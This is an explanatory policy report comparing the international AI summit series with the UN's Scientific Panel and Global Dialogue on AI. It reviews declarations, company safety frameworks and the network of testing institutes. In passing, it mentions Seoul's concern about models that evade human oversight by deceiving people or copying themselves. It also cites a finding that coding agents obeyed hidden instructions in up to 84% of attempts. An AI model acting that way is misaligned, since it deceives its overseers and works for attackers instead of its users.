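# Should the International AI Summits Continue, or Should AI Governance Move to the UN and Other Established Bodies?

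## What is being decided: two kinds of forum and four possible futures

Since November 2023, governments have met at international summits on artificial intelligence, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Ministers, heads of government, technology executives and researchers attend, and the host normally tries to finish with a declaration, a joint political statement that is not legally binding. Each host country runs its own summit, and the series has no founding treaty, parent organisation, charter, fixed membership or permanent staff.

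The United Nations has meanwhile built its own forum. In September 2024 its member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that called for two new institutions on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess evidence but make no policy recommendations. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It first met in July 2026.

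Governments now have two regular places to discuss how to steer AI, in addition to many older ones. Before the Paris summit, Velasco warned in *The AI Summit Series* that senior officials and executives cannot attend every AI event and will skip those that offer nothing distinct. This is the practical reason for the dispute over whether the summits should continue and how they should relate to the UN.

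Even the numbering of the summits is set by custom. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, treats the first three as one series. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the policy research institute IAPS, counts New Delhi as the fourth, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) presents the next one as the fifth.

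| Date | Summit series | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | |
| 22 September 2024 | | Member states adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | |
| 26 August 2025 | | General Assembly resolution 79/325 establishes the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue |
| 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi | |
| 6–7 July 2026 | | First Global Dialogue, Geneva |
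| 3–4 May 2027 | | Second Global Dialogue, New York |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | |

### How a host-run summit differs from a multilateral body

A multilateral body is a standing organisation or process that states create, with members, rules and a mandate (a task and the authority to carry it out, often for a fixed time). The UN and the OECD are both multilateral bodies. The UN is a universal forum, open to all 193 member states on formally equal terms. The OECD is a club of mostly wealthy market economies, and China is not a member. Since 2024 it has integrated the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI, founded in 2020) into its own AI work. Groups of selected states such as the G7 are small-group forums, which diplomats often call "minilateral". Because the UN and the OECD differ so much in reach, an argument for moving AI governance to the UN is not an argument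 for moving it to the OECD, though both count as established bodies.

The host of a summit decides whom to invite. The British government invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park, and the same group was invited back for Seoul, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). Later hosts invited many more countries, and more than 100 sent delegates to New Delhi. Hosts also include companies, researchers and civil society alongside governments, which makes the summits "multistakeholder". However, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that civil society and academics have had little meaningful say at any of the four summits. The Global Dialogue also admits these groups, but UN member states can attend without an invitation. According to the United Nations' *Global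 Dialogue on AI Governance* page, 163 countries sent delegations to the first one. The two forums no longer differ greatly in how many countries attend, but a summit host can still leave a government out.

The host also sets the agenda, and Velasco and colleagues found that each summit's focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. Britain wanted to discuss the safety of the most advanced systems. France ran five workstreams, including one on the future of work, and India organised its programme around seven "chakras". For Geneva, the Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the event. The organisers of the Global Dialogue have less freedom because UN member states set its scope. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and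 functioning* (2025), the text of resolution 79/325, lists seven subjects, from safe systems to open-source software, and excludes military AI. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose each year's main topics within those limits.

A summit has no voting rules. The host circulates a text, and each government decides whether to endorse it. At the Paris summit, any hope of consensus had gone by the second day, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. The *Times* had by then reported that the United States wanted no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impacts or the United Nations. A year later, some 91 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy.

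At the UN, the General Assembly makes decisions, and it can do so over objections. It adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, but Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that it appointed the panel's members by a recorded vote of 117 to two. The Global Dialogue has no such power, and its co-chairs write a summary of what people said. Comparisons between "the summits" and "the UN" tend to blur this difference. The Dialogue is a meeting, like a summit, and the Assembly can create, renew or close it.

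After a summit ends, nobody has a formal duty to check whether participants kept their commitments. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update of the earlier memo, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found only an ad hoc secretariat, the office that runs an organisation between meetings. Outsiders have partly stepped in. The non-profit Partnership on AI, for example, undertakes in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track progress on past and future summit commitments. The Global Dialogue does have a joint secretariat, drawn from the Secretary-General's office, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (United Nations, 2026). But the Assembly asked for that support "within existing resources", so the Dialogue depends on borrowed staff and voluntary contributions.

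The summits and the UN differ less in legal force than one might expect. CEPA pointed out that the New Delhi declaration creates no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability, and a co-chairs' summary creates none either. General Assembly resolutions can set up bodies inside the UN and instruct its staff, but they generally do not bind states in their own conduct. The UN's advantage is that it already has a procedure for turning discussions into law, even if it is a long one. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, expects member states to review the Global Digital Compact between October 2027 and August 2028, and notes that they could use the review to launch talks on an international legal instrument. They could also use it to shut down the UN's AI work. Governments at a summit could start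 treaty talks too, but they would have to create a procedure first.

### Six tasks a forum may perform

People who disagree about the summits often have different jobs in mind. At least six are worth keeping apart:

- Drawing political attention, so that presidents and prime ministers spend time on AI and don't leave it to their digital ministries.
- Assessing the science, so that governments argue from a common body of evidence.
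- Obtaining voluntary commitments from companies: public promises that carry no legal penalty if a company breaks them.
- Making rules, anywhere from shared technical standards to a treaty.
- Building capacity, which means computing power, skills and regulatory expertise in countries that have little of them.
- Responding to incidents, by sharing reports of harm and agreeing in advance what to do in an emergency.

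The summits and the UN are both already candidates for several of these. The summit series commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and the UN now has the Scientific Panel. Velasco suggested that the summits could back a shared framework for rapid response to incidents, drawing on the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models and study their risks (some have since changed their names). *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, looks to the UN process for compatible incident reporting.

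The best forum for one task can be a poor one for another. At the Seoul summit, AI companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Frontier AI means general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones available. Velasco argues that forums built mainly around states, such as the G7 and G20, could not have produced these commitments. The argument is plausible because only a handful of companies build such systems. The commitments depended on those companies being present with governments watching, and the absence of some 165 UN member states did little harm.

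The same guest list looks much worse for capacity-building. It included only three African governments (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), so most of the countries with the greatest need had no chance to say what they lacked. The issue is important to them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the first Global Dialogue. Most other groups put safety first.

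Velasco's half of the example is now slightly out of date, though. In June 2026 France brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to the G7 summit at Évian, where they joined the leaders for a working lunch. The AI summits are no longer almost the only forum offering that kind of access, but it is unclear whether the G7 can use it to secure a set of commitments.

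### Four answers that people run together

The first option, and the default, is to continue as now. Hosts are chosen informally. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, the Swiss president announced in New Delhi that the country was ready, and the United Arab Emirates had already come forward for 2028. The Emirates will also co-chair the Geneva summit, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*. Velasco and colleagues want reform, but they concede that a host with wide discretion will put its prestige behind the event, and that rigid rules could keep countries away. In *What AI Summits Are For*, Leicht sees little prospect of binding treaties or global safety standards in the present climate and treats the summits as platforms for conversations and announcements, a standard by which a non-binding declaration is no great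 failure.

Reformers would keep the summits but change how they run. The Oxford memo by Velasco and colleagues recommends a small permanent team, a "troika" of past, present and next hosts who plan together, and a separate track for the governance of the most advanced systems. Some of the angriest critics also want reform. DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts but limited opportunities* (2025) charges that the summits "are not meant to have any real impact", but calls for a redesign because, it argues, no other inclusive venue exists. That premise was fair in February 2025 but is weaker now that the Global Dialogue has met. Calls for results continued in November 2026, when the Swiss parliamentarian Andrey (2026) insisted in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that Geneva must produce more than a nice group photo.

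A third answer combines two separate proposals, linking the summits with the UN or merging them into it. Linking keeps both in place and coordinates them, for instance by aligning dates and sharing findings. Some of this already happens. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, presented the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to the New Delhi summit, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). The Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* listing says the Geneva summit will run alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit. The first Global Dialogue also produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a supranational regulator. Chatham House supports the proposal but admits that such a Dialogue cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

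Merging goes further, consolidating the work of several forums in one institution or under one coordinating process. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) argues that the UN must lead on global AI governance. That position leans towards merging, although summits could continue under a UN lead. UN officials have asked for less. According to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, they describe the Dialogue as a complement to existing initiatives and say they do not want to centralise governance.

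The last answer is to end the series and hand over its tasks. The arguments for this are that leaders have limited time, a declaration can pass for action, and a standing alternative now exists. Yet even severe critics tend not to go this far. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* comes closest, demanding an end to the age of "polite summit declarations and non-binding commitments". But it calls for meaningful international agreements instead, and a yearly dialogue that ends in a summary would hardly meet that demand. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) expects real solutions to come from smaller expert and regional gatherings, but still prefers an imperfect summit to none.

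If the summits ended, other bodies would also have to take over each of their tasks. The Scientific Panel could assess the evidence, but the task of securing company promises is harder to reassign. The UN system's nearest equivalent to the summits for that task is probably the AI for Good Global Commission, launched in July 2026, which includes heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues report that the commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

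No single body can choose among these answers. The summit series has no charter to dissolve, so it will end when no government offers to host the next one. The General Assembly will decide the Global Dialogue's future, and it may well be reviewing the Compact while the United Arab Emirates prepares the 2028 summit.

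## What the four summits produced and what became of it

The first four summits left behind a handful of declarations, a set of safety promises from AI companies, a network of government testing institutes and some very large investment figures. It is fairly easy to check that these exist, but harder to work out whether the summits were responsible for them.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and kept it small. All 28 countries present, including Britain, signed the final text together with the European Union, and New Zealand signed almost a year later. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledged that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern. The signatories made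 milder promises, to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies that could differ from country to country. Their only deadline was to meet again in 2024.

On the second day, a smaller group agreed on a more practical plan, recorded in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries, the EU and the leading American and French AI developers would cooperate on testing new models before and after release. China had signed the declaration but was not part of this plan. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do some of the testing. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement, reports that the companies agreed to support independent tests of their next models. It also mentions £80 million from Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others for responsible AI development in Africa.

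The testing plan started slowly. In late April 2024, less than six months after Bletchley Park, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given the British institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The situation had improved somewhat by February 2025, when RUSI described British and American work with companies on pre-release testing as ongoing but not yet well developed.

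Britain and South Korea had planned the next summit as a small virtual meeting, but it grew into a two-day event that produced three government texts. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals, and an annex on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer Ministerial Statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley Park but did not sign this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. China attended in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports that China declined to sign but did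 not rule out taking part in future.

The Ministerial Statement contains arguably the most specific promise governments have made at any of the summits. Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. They had in mind models that could help a non-state group acquire chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They wanted proposals ready before the summit in France.

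The proposals do not seem to have arrived. Transformer, admittedly a fierce critic of the Paris summit, wrote that it entirely ignored the Seoul promises on thresholds. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists Paris priorities ranging from market concentration to the future of work, but thresholds are not among them.

### Paris and New Delhi

France chose India as co-chair and renamed the event the AI Action Summit, which was much bigger than the earlier summits. The final statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), mentions participants from over 100 countries, but that figure covers companies, researchers and civil society groups as well as governments. It applies only to civil uses of AI, and the organisers say the earlier summits' texts did too.

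Counts of the governments that signed the Paris statement differ. ThePrint counted 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union, Climate Action counted 61 plus the same two unions, and HCAMag put the total at 64. Late additions may explain the difference. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused, and RUSI reports that several other countries from the Bletchley Park group also refused. The British government, which had started the summit series fifteen months earlier, complained that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with harder questions of national security.

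India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Its declaration has seven pillars, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the contents as voluntary principles for AI development, access, trust and cooperation. India had most of the wording before it knew who would support it. A revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) still leaves the number of countries blank.

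Sources disagree on how many countries endorsed the summit's declaration. On the closing day, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The total later rose to 91. Casovan (2026), in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, counts 91 countries, but *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, from the Indian reference site Vikaspedia, counts 91 countries and organisations together. If the two organisations are still in the total, at most 89 countries endorsed it. Attendance was higher, at more than 100 countries.

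Either way, the support was broad. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) names the EU and Britain among the endorsers, as well as the United States and China.

| Text | Endorsed by | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
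| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | About 90 countries and international organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States and China have therefore put their names to the same summit declaration twice, at Bletchley Park and in New Delhi.

The summits' names reflect the change of theme, from safety to action to impact. Discussions in New Delhi were largely about getting people to use AI. Casovan, who attended, heard languages discussed in almost every session, and the Indian government presented eight home-grown models that should eventually cover the country's 22 recognised languages. But she also heard more than she had expected about international cooperation and shared tools, and felt that the discussion had almost shifted back towards that of the Bletchley Park summit.

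### Did the companies keep their Seoul promises?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the easiest product of the summits to test because the companies that signed them set themselves a deadline. In May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, explaining how they would decide whether a model is too dangerous to build or release and what they would do if it is.

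AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, shows how far the promises went. The companies would:

- assess the severe risks of their models, including before release;
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
- say how they would keep risks below those thresholds, for example by protecting unreleased models from theft;
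- in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not bring the risk down;
- tell the public how they were carrying all this out, unless doing so would itself create risk or give away sensitive commercial information.

They also kept the right to change their approach, on condition that they explained the changes and the reasons in public.

The original sixteen included most of the leading American developers, along with Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia and the start-up Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China.

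The official programme in Paris did not cover the company frameworks due by then. According to RUSI, participating organisations hastily arranged their own sessions on them in hotels around the city. About a week later the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found that most of the sixteen companies had not fully kept their promises. Its press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), names Mistral, Meta and xAI among them.

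Some of the companies that missed the deadline later produced a framework, and by May 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The number has hardly changed since. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Zhu (2026) found twelve in September 2026 in *Silent Revision*. That is 60% of the twenty signatories, more than a year and a half after the deadline.

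An undated list on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page names six signatories that have published no framework, namely Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.ai. IBM has summarised its existing practices and Samsung has written a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counts neither among the twelve. The six include all three Chinese signatories, though *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) rightly points out that this isn't a specifically Chinese failing. Chinese companies have also made safety commitments at home, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) found very similar to the Seoul text, with promises to test models for severe threats and to be open about what the models can do. The absence of a framework therefore does not prove that the ideas failed to reach China.

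The twelve companies that did publish frameworks have not all covered what they promised. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the frameworks, but not in those from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. The Seoul text mentions halting both release and development, but nine companies set out conditions for halting a release and only eight for halting development.

The wording can also leave a company a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. No company scored above 50% on the policy of pausing development until safeguards are good enough. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant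 system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

These very low scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, because Stelling and colleagues used a much more demanding standard. A company could score 18% while keeping every promise it made in Seoul. The researchers also judged what companies wrote, not what they did. The more informative figure is perhaps the 54% that a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion. The field is young, but that can't fully explain a company's low score if its rivals have already written something better.

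Zhu's study is more directly relevant to Seoul because it concerns the promise to explain changes. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks with each company's own account of what it had changed. Where companies had published an account, they did not specifically identify 64% of the material changes. If a general mention of the kind of commitment affected is enough, the figure falls to 30%. Excluding additions, three quarters of the changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document, and companies were less likely to identify a weakening than a strengthening. Google DeepMind, for instance, dropped the example "2x" from a threshold for AI that accelerates research and development, while announcing that it had sharpened its capability levels. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

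These results call for caution because only one person worked on the study, designing it and settling the disputed cases. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study. The 30% is probably the safer figure, since the coders agreed much more often when applying the lenient standard. A company might also reply that it promised in Seoul to explain only changes of approach. That defence works for small edits but is weak for xAI, which explained nothing.

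Outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* starts from this problem and notes that Anthropic and G42 have said they will commission outside reviews.

The promise has since gained some legal backing. A California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the European Commission's AI Office a framework and keep it up to date. For the companies under these rules, a framework is no longer just a promise made at a summit, and this will probably do more to keep the practice going than anything that might be added in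 Geneva.

### The network of testing institutes

The annex that leaders signed in Seoul contained a "shared ambition" to build an international network around the science of AI safety. Within six months, in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes started with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. These are the signatories of the Seoul Declaration without Germany and Italy, plus Kenya. China, India and the next two summit hosts, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, are not members.

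At a San Diego meeting in December 2025, the members changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States had previously chaired the network.

The network's work is technical. Its original mission statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, set four priorities, including research on risks and the testing of models. Members now concentrate on how to run a good evaluation. After San Diego they agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and test models in different languages, because safeguards may work differently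 from one language to another. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), also lists questions the members could not settle, including how much evaluators should reveal about methods that might help someone replicate a dangerous capability.

In 2026 the network finished its first guide to best practice, meant for independent evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide covers topics including how to choose benchmarks and how to get a model to show the full extent of its abilities. The guidance is useful, particularly for making results from different countries comparable, but it gives no institute the power to make a company hand over a model.

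The network no longer depends on the summits for its meetings. It met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS and in Seoul in 2026 alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, both among the largest AI research conferences. Between those meetings, members planned to meet at the New Delhi summit. If the summits stopped, the network would lose a convenient venue and perhaps some attention from ministers. It would be harmed far more if member governments stopped paying for their institutes.

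### The investment announcements

Leaders have also used the summits to announce investment. In Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then announced a €200 billion investment fund for European AI. In New Delhi, Vaishnaw claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*, but the headline of Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives the figure as $200 billion.

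Two reports of the same event differ by $50 billion, which suggests that nobody is counting the pledges carefully. The pledges are also much harder to follow up than the company frameworks, which anyone can look for on a company's website. An investment total combines many projects with different owners and timetables, and private investors can delay or cancel a project without breaking a promise to the summit, so it's best to treat the figures as statements of intent.

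Some smaller announcements did not involve sums like those above, but they had clear owners, so outsiders know whom to ask about them. The International Energy Agency announced at the Paris summit that it would launch an observatory on AI's electricity use on 10 April 2025, according to Climate Action. France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the ITU set up a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, UNEP reported.

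### What would have happened without a summit?

Much of what has been described so far might have happened without the summits. Governments and companies were already working on AI safety in 2023, and people like to make announcements at events that heads of state attend.

The investment figures are the clearest example of this. Companies build data centres because they expect to make money from them, and a summit mainly affects when they announce their plans. It may also change where a few are built, since the host government has a strong incentive to offer land, power and permits in time for the event. Crediting the Paris summit with €109 billion would still greatly overstate its effect. The energy observatory is similar, because the agency that announced it already existed and could have started it without a summit.

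The evidence is mixed on whether the summits led to the company frameworks. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company published such a policy that September, before the governments met at Bletchley Park. By the time of the Seoul summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the Seoul commitments as drawing on them. For these three companies, the commitments mostly recorded what they were already doing. The summits may still have had some influence, because the British government had pressed leading companies to publish their safety policies ahead of Bletchley Park, and seven did.

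The case for the summits is stronger for the other companies, and it rests on timing. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025. Since twelve existed by May, around seven must have appeared in the first five months of that year, shortly before or after the Paris deadline. The deadline probably contributed. Velasco and colleagues argue that regular summits turned early discussions into firm commitments, and that the attention of heads of state strengthened the safety teams inside companies. They wrote this before Paris and with help from the organisers of earlier summits, so it was partly a forecast by people with a stake in the series. The forecast held up reasonably well, at least on the number of frameworks.

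All twelve companies on METR's list signed the Seoul commitments, but this doesn't show that signing made a difference, because a company that already planned to publish a framework had little reason not to sign. Nvidia and Magic signed only three days before the Paris summit, so their signatures are very unlikely to have prompted the work.

Another complication is that laws in California and the EU would have forced the largest developers to write frameworks by 2026 at the latest, even without the Seoul summit. On that view, the summits brought the frameworks forward by perhaps a year. But Velasco and colleagues say that the EU's code of practice built on the summit commitments. If they are right, the legal duty is partly a result of the summits and can't simply be treated as what would have happened without them. How much credit the summits deserve depends largely on this point, which is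 hard to settle without knowing what the code's drafters would have written otherwise.

The summits probably spread an existing practice faster and further than it would have spread without them. Naver, G42 and Cohere were under less public scrutiny than OpenAI or Google, so a promise to two governments probably influenced them more. The results were mixed. Cohere's framework has the lowest score in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, but G42 is the only one of the twelve companies with a proper management-level risk committee.

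The network of institutes is more closely linked to a summit. Leaders set out the aim in Seoul in May 2024, and largely the same governments had carried it out by November. Members still trace their work to the Seoul text, as the Australian Government did when reporting on a later meeting in Vancouver. Some cooperation would have happened without the summits. Britain had a Frontier AI Taskforce before Bletchley Park and would presumably have worked with the Americans anyway, but it is less clear that Kenya would have joined the network.

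Ministers in Seoul made their failed promise on risk thresholds at the same time as the companies made theirs, and with the same deadline. Most of the companies eventually produced a document, but the governments appear to have produced nothing. One difference is that each company had made a promise in its own name, so groups such as METR and the Midas Project could publish a list of who had delivered. The ministers had only a joint "ambition", so no single government was late. It probably didn't help that the next host wanted to focus on other subjects.

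## How the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue work

No one was responsible for checking what ministers had done about their Seoul promise on risk thresholds. At the UN, by contrast, before the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue had met, governments spent most of a year negotiating what each would do, who could take part and when to reconsider the arrangement.

### From the Compact to resolution 79/325

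Both bodies originated with the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres convened. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, explains that the group spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that governments needed a common factual basis. In September 2024, member states wrote a panel and a dialogue into the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future, but left the details for later.

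Negotiations over the details lasted until August 2025. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) collects the main points from consultations with governments in January and February, and outside groups had their own session. The UN General Assembly draft of 17 July, the fourth revision, limited both bodies to non-military AI. Resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted on 26 August, kept that limit.

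Governments argued over how much say they should have in the Panel's work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have a bigger part in nominating the Panel's experts and a channel for giving it administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. Keeping the Panel independent of large technology companies was much less controversial. The final text gives governments a role at the beginning and end of selecting the experts, but none in the experts' writing.

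### Who sits on the Panel and who pays for it

The Secretary-General starts selecting the panel's members with an open call and published criteria. Governments can nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must give their nominations "due consideration". He then recommends 40 people, whom the UN General Assembly appoints. The Assembly allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same employer or institution, and it barred UN employees. It did not exclude people who work for AI companies.

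The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, over two objections, and their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Sorting them by the UN's regional groups gives this distribution:

| UN regional group | Members of the Panel |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including Canada, the US, Australia, Israel and Türkiye) | 15 |
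| Asia-Pacific | 10 |
| Africa | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |

The resolution asks for "balanced geographic representation" without defining it. The Western group has about 30 of the UN's 193 member states but more than a third of the Panel's seats, while Africa's 54 countries have a fifth. The Panel is still much broader geographically than the AI industry. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and the two countries together have four of the 40 seats.

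Panel members serve as individuals, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. They elect two co-chairs, who must be one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

Candidates have to disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members have to keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures. It also doesn't specify who should judge them or when a member should step aside.

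Like the Dialogue, the Panel has no budget line of its own and relies on borrowed UN staff and voluntary contributions, which must be disclosed publicly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists four donors in its first report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. The Panel's secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without these donors. Most of the staff come from elsewhere in the UN system. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates them, three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from bodies such as the ITU and UNESCO.

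The Panel must give the Assembly one summary report a year, which it presents at the Global Dialogue. It can add shorter briefs on particular themes, and the co-chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year. Bengio and Ressa gave one of these updates in New York in June 2026. The Panel synthesises existing research. It does no testing of its own and has no right to demand data from companies, so if outsiders know too little about a model, it can only point that out.

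### The first report

The Panel met for the first time in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. Members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Ressa told reporters that members wrote the report in about a month and a half. The first comprehensive report should follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

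The report covers seven domains:

| Domain | Example of what the Panel found |
|---|---|
| AI science and where it is heading | Progress has not slowed. One study found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Tools built for a single task bring measurable gains, but only where local services can support them |
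| The economy | Employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security and the environment | Attackers tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims from AI models tuned to persuade were as persuasive as true ones |
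| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages |
| Governance | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure whether they work |

Ressa reduced all this to three headlines for the press: the pace is not slowing, power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed.

The Panel relied largely on benchmarks to measure the pace of AI progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The data run only to May, which Ressa admitted already felt like a while ago.

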